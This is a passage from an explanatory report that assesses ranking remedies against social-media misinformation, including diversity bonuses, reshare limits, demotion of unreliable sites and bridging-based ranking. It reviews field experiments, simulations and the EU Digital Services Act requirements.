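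Companies can also help each other find these networks. Meta found the Russian network with 200 Page followers after OpenAI shared information about it. The network promoted an invented research institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned for the same campaign. The network's small following suggests that the two companies caught it before it had built an audience, though it may have been bad at attracting one.

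Reporting a weakness doesn't guarantee that a platform will fix it. Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the fake trends in July 2019 and again in June 2020, with details of the accounts involved. Twitter acknowledged the attacks and said it would pass the details to the relevant team. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

Truong and colleagues recommend doing more to stop fake accounts from gaining followers. They suggest asking accounts that post at very high rates to prove that a person runs them, and warning users who are about to follow an account that posts low-quality content. Their simulation supports the aim, since infiltration did the most damage, but it did not test either measure. The warnings would not reduce infiltration (γ) if ordinary users ignored them.

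## Which changes to ranking reduce the effect, and what do they cost?

A platform can change what its popularity signal counts, which items it moves up or down, or which users get which recommender. In the clearest success, a search engine moved unreliable sites down its results and halved the clicks on them. Most remedies aimed at popularity or social ties have had weaker tests, and the largest recent field experiment on ranking measured political hostility, not misinformation.

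| Remedy | Strongest test so far | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by the political diversity of an audience | Stored browsing data | Reliability of recommended sites |
| Removing predicted comments and shares from the score | Live use on Facebook's political posts | None reported |
| Feeds without reshares | Three-month field experiment | Exposure to untrustworthy sources |
| Circuit breakers for viral posts | Simulation | Spread of fake news |
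| Moving unreliable sites down | Randomised test on a live search engine | Clicks on those sites |
| More varied lists | Simulation, plus an online experiment on clicks | Spread of fake news; clicks and relevance |
| Rewarding approval across political groups | Six-month field experiment | Polarisation, time spent, user experience |
| A separate recommender for superspreaders | Proposal based on a simulation | Misleading share of lists; spread |

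### Ranking by who visits, not how many

In *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (2020), Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues looked for a better signal of a news site's reliability than the size of its audience. They combined the browsing records of 6,890 Americans from 2016 to 2019 with NewsGuard's reliability scores for 3,765 sites. The number of people who visited a site had almost no correlation with its score (0.03).

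The political mix of a site's visitors was more informative about its reliability. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican), and the researchers defined a site's diversity, δ, as the variance of its visitors' positions. After the researchers controlled for the visitors' average position, diversity had a correlation of 0.38 with reliability. The relationship was nearly five times as steep for sites with mostly Republican visitors as for those with mostly Democratic visitors.

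They then added a diversity bonus to ordinary user-based collaborative filtering:

new score = predicted rating + 1 / (1 + e^−(δ − 4.25))

The 4.25 is the average diversity of all sites. Some invented audiences show how the bonus works.

| Visitors | Diversity (δ) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All strong Republicans | 0 | 0.01 |
| 90% strong Republicans, 10% strong Democrats | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Spread evenly over the seven positions | 4 | 0.44 |
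| Half strong Democrats, half strong Republicans | 9 | 0.99 |
| All independents | 0 | 0.01 |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. A site that only independents read gets the same bonus as one that only one side's partisans read.

With the bonus, recommended sites were significantly more reliable than the sites people were already visiting and those recommended by plain collaborative filtering or a most-popular ranking. The improvement was largest for people who had been visiting the least reliable sites. Plain collaborative filtering had often recommended less reliable sites than people were already visiting.

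The new lists were slightly less relevant, as measured by how well they predicted people's visits, and the difference was statistically significant only for short lists. That difference still matters, because people look most at the top few places. The loss may also look small because the original predictions were poor. Simply ranking sites by overall popularity predicted visits better than either version. The test only reordered sites that each person had visited, so it can't show whether people would accept an unfamiliar site with a more mixed audience.

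The bonus is probably large enough to decide much of the ranking. The predicted ratings are based on each site's share of a user's visits, multiplied by the logarithm of how rare visits to that site are overall. A site that gets 1% of a user's visits and one in 10,000 of all visits would have a rating of about 0.09, while the bonus is 0.42 higher for an evenly spread audience than for an all-Republican one.

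The method needs no list of bad sites, so it avoids one kind of labelling error, but it can still lower the ranking of a reliable site with a one-sided audience. Bhadani and colleagues checked how often trustworthy sites dropped out of the recommendations and found no consistent difference between left-leaning and right-leaning sites.

They also warn that fake accounts could imitate a diverse audience. If a site had 100 visitors, all strong Republicans, 16 fake strong Democrats would raise its diversity to the average. Pushing a balanced site's diversity below average is harder. If the site had 50 strong Democrats and 50 strong Republicans, it would take 266 fake accounts from one side. The method therefore depends on how well a platform can detect fake partisan accounts.

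Evidence from Facebook is broadly consistent with the idea. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found clusters of fairly reliable news sites near the political centre, although it measured each site's political position, not the variety of its audience. CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, has developed a version for individual posts. It combines the political range of the people who engage with a post with the emotions in their responses. This version reached the final of a competition for alternative feed algorithms but was not among those the organisers tested on users.

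### Damping the popularity signal

The simplest way to reduce the effect of popularity is to shrink large share counts, for example by taking their square root. A post with 10,000 shares then scores ten times as high as a post with 100, instead of 100 times as high. This changes the order of posts only if the score also includes something besides shares, such as relevance, which can then more easily outweigh popularity.

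A platform can also stop ranking posts higher for particular reactions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on a workshop with platform staff, reports that in 2019 Facebook found posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by its own scoring system. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they ranked political and health content.

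This change conflicts with Li and Gao's proposal for X, which counts predicted replies as a mildly good sign. Facebook evidently gave political posts no boost for expected comments. A rule that works on one platform could therefore backfire on another. Facebook's approach also relies on software to recognise political posts, and a false political story that the software misses keeps its full ranking advantage. Someone could exploit this by presenting a political rumour as celebrity gossip.

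Another option is to reduce the influence of the most extreme users, who liked and shared more than others in the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a test of this idea with 2,000 US partisans on Bluesky. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they used an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one that gave extreme political users less weight. According to Northwestern University (2026), the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Giving extreme users less weight reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This suggests that users lose little from the change, but it doesn't show that they saw less misleading content,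 since toxic posts can be true and polite posts can be false.

Platforms could also hide like and share counts. *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (2020) found that seeing these counts in a simulated feed made people more vulnerable to low-credibility posts. Hiding them removes a hint about what is worth reading and leaves the ranking unchanged. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, review the case for replacing likes with feedback about trust. A recommender could use that feedback to rank posts, though fake accounts can give it as easily as they give likes.

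### Slowing reshares

Limits on resharing slow or shorten chains of reshares, whatever the post contains. In the earlier example of a site without ranking, each view of the rumour account's post led to an average of 0.4 further views, which turned 6,000 initial views into 10,000. If the site allowed people to reshare only posts they got directly from the author, the post would get 6,000 × 1.4 = 8,400 views, a loss of 16%. The newspaper's post, which people rarely reshared, would lose only 0.2% of its views. An accurate post that people reshared as eagerly as the rumour would also lose 16%.

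The 2020 Facebook experiment that removed reshares altogether went further, and reduced people's knowledge of the news along with their exposure to untrustworthy sources.

A virality circuit breaker is a milder measure that slows or pauses a post once it spreads unusually fast. The Integrity Institute's *Flatten virality curves* suggests, for example, that once a post passes a threshold, the number of people who can comment on it each day be limited to twice the previous day's number. A post with 100 commenters on one day could have at most 102,400 ten days later. It could still become enormous, but moderators would have more than a week to review it.

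The trigger is hard to choose. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* discusses 100,000 interactions as a possible trigger but acknowledges that this would often be too high, especially for posts from low-trust sites. A low trigger would also slow evacuation notices and breaking news. People could avoid the trigger by posting the same false video from 50 accounts, each with its own allowance. If comments had a daily limit, fake accounts could use it up on a fact-check before real readers arrived.

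In *An Empirical Analysis of Intervention Strategies’ Effectiveness for Countering Misinformation Amplification*, Pathak and Spezzano (2024) used two Twitter datasets to simulate circuit breakers and accuracy nudges, which prompt people to think about whether a story is true. Both were generally successful when added to collaborative filtering and content-based recommenders, but how well they worked depended on how many users were keen to spread fake news.

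The paper's positive conclusion does not extend to popularity-based and network-based recommenders, although it names these as the largest contributors to the spread of misinformation. Pathak and colleagues' PolitiFact simulation suggests one reason. Under the linear threshold model, seed users made up 77% of a false story's reach with the most-popular recommender, so a breaker that stopped every later share would have cut reach by only 23%. For the trust-based recommender, the figure is 49%. To reduce reach further, a breaker would also have to remove the story from the recommendation lists before most users saw it.

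*Circumventing Misinformation Controls* (Pathak and Spezzano, 2025), a follow-up simulation, found that both interventions generally remained effective when people tried to evade them. Real evaders can invent tactics that a simulation doesn't include, so a live test would be more convincing.

### Moving unreliable sources down

*It's the Algorithm* reports a randomised field test with the search engine DuckDuckGo. The test covered over 463,000 results pages for searches about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in six languages and ten countries. Every page contained at least one link to a Russian state-affiliated outlet with a record of publishing false information. On some pages, the search engine moved these links down. Other pages carried a warning, a summary of the facts or a row of related news stories.

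| Change to the results page | Effect on clicks on the listed outlets |
|---|---|
| Strong demotion | Fell from 5.84% to 2.90% |
| Weaker demotion | Fell to about 4.2% |
| Panels with warnings or facts | No significant change |
| Row of related news | No significant change, but 40% more clicks on news links |

Moving a listed outlet down one place in the search results cut the odds of a click by about 26%, compared with 21% for ordinary news. Demotion did not make people significantly more likely to leave without clicking on anything, so it did little visible harm to the search engine.

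Social feeds may respond differently from search, where people have several other results to choose from, because a post may also reach them through friends. Still, evidence from Facebook during the 2020 election is consistent with a similar effect. Its ranked feed, which penalised repeatedly flagged sources, contained less untrustworthy content than its chronological feed.

The main harm comes from labelling whole sites. In the earlier example of source ratings, a demotion that halved clicks on the untrustworthy site would reduce the reach of its 30 false articles, but also of the 70 that weren't false. It would not affect the 10 false articles from reputable outlets. An outlet can also avoid the demotion by moving to a new web address or posting screenshots instead of links.

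### More varied lists

More diverse lists, which Pathak and Spezzano linked to less spread of misleading content in simulations, may have no downside for platforms. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) reports an online experiment in which more diverse news lists got more clicks and users considered them more relevant.

But these benefits may come from different changes. Verachtert and colleagues studied how varied the topics were within a list, whereas the reduction in spread seems to depend on different users getting different stories.

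Giving different people different lists can also make fact-checking harder, because more false stories circulate. Favouring variety doesn't require judging what is false, so wrong labels can't do any harm, but it doesn't keep false items out either. Someone could exploit a rule that favours variety by publishing the same hoax under several topics. Fernández and colleagues offer guidelines for adapting recommenders, including smaller neighbourhoods in collaborative filtering, but these also come from stored data and simulated feedback.

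### Rewarding approval across political groups

Bridging-based ranking favors posts that appeal to people who normally disagree. Suppose 40% of left-wing viewers and 2% of right-wing viewers approve of one post, while 12% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, ranking by average approval puts the first post ahead, 21% to 12%. Ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates puts the second post ahead, 12% to 2%.

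*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field test of such ideas. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of US users. The researchers had randomly assigned the 9,386 people in the sample to their usual feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative, "Diverse Approval", replaced political and social posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Another, "Add News", inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied sources, which made up to 15% of the feed.

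Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The two alternatives with significant effects on their own were "Add News" and one that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down. "Diverse Approval" had no significant effect on its own.

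The alternatives reduced time on Facebook by an average of 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes. They increased time on X by an average of 0.32 minutes, although "Diverse Approval" significantly reduced it. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall. "Add News" had the largest drop and didn't significantly improve users' knowledge of the news.

Stray and colleagues suspect that a platform-wide change would have larger effects, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt what they post. The researchers also could only alter feeds on desktop computers. But their main outcomes did not include exposure to misleading content, so the experiment can't show whether bridging reduces it.

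*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that compared ranking algorithms and did measure accuracy. Personalised engagement ranking showed people posts they liked, but left them with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any other algorithm tested. The paper reports partial support for the idea that bridging promotes consensus, and for "intelligence-based ranking", which is meant to improve accuracy. The summary in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) states more confidently that both approaches can work.

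Bridging has a drawback for public debate. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied it to 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version could improve the quality of the sites at the top but could also push down links about controversial topics. An accurate report on abortion might rank below a recipe because the two sides agree about the recipe. The researchers suggest taking topics into account, which could mean comparing reports on abortion only with each other.

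Posts that both sides approve of can also be false. The "Miracle cure" story on the invented news site isn't partisan, so it could rank very high. Manipulators could fake approval from the side that dislikes their post or, where a language model judges posts, write posts to suit the model. Despite these problems, the Ash Center, a policy centre at Harvard, argues that bridging should be the default, partly because chronological feeds reward whoever posts most.

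### A different recommender for superspreaders

If a platform has similar numbers of superspreaders and other users, Pathak and colleagues propose giving superspreaders a content-based recommender and everyone else collaborative filtering. They base this on their PolitiFact simulation, where 636 of 1,028 users were superspreaders. Where superspreaders are rare, as in the health data, they recommend the content-based method for everybody.

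Live platforms are presumably more like the health data, so the conditions for treating the groups differently would seldom arise. That may be fortunate, because detection works badly when superspreaders are rare. If software correctly classified 90% of superspreaders and 90% of other users, 94% of the people it flagged in the PolitiFact data would be superspreaders. In the health data, where 92 of 5,406 users are superspreaders, only 13% would be.

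The label can also be unfair when it is technically correct. With a threshold of 60%, someone who shared five false stories out of eight is a superspreader, while someone who shared 400 out of 1,000 isn't. Pathak and colleagues note that some superspreaders simply have trouble recognising false news. If a platform used source ratings, it would probably label conservatives more often, because their news links had lower ratings in the data from Angermaier and colleagues. People assigned the content-based recommender would also get less relevant recommendations, judging by its weaker predictions. Deliberate spreaders could easily avoid the label by sharing some accurate stories. Someone who had shared nine false stories and no accurate ones would need to add only seven accurate ones to fall below 60%.

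A more basic problem is that the proposal changes what superspreaders see, but not how widely a platform distributes their posts. Menczer told the Pulitzer Center that well-known and even verified users spread much of the misinformation, and that platforms have been less tough on them than on covert operations. Limiting how widely a recommender distributes their posts would address this more directly, but it would also restrict the reach of politicians and commentators, and wrongly restricting an account would affect its whole audience.

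Platforms could instead try to change the network. Network-based recommendation assumes that every followed account deserves trust, and Pathak's dissertation takes steps towards correcting this with a recommender that favours trustworthy neighbours. Asking users to change their own networks looks less promising. In the field experiment *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), nudges to people who followed misinformation accounts did not change whom they followed.

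### What EU law requires

Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, large platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate and public health, and must consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find, such as testing and adapting recommenders, but doesn't prescribe any of the remedies tested here.

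Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed can meet this requirement, but so can a popularity-based recommender, such as a list of the most popular posts in the country, because it needs no information about the reader.
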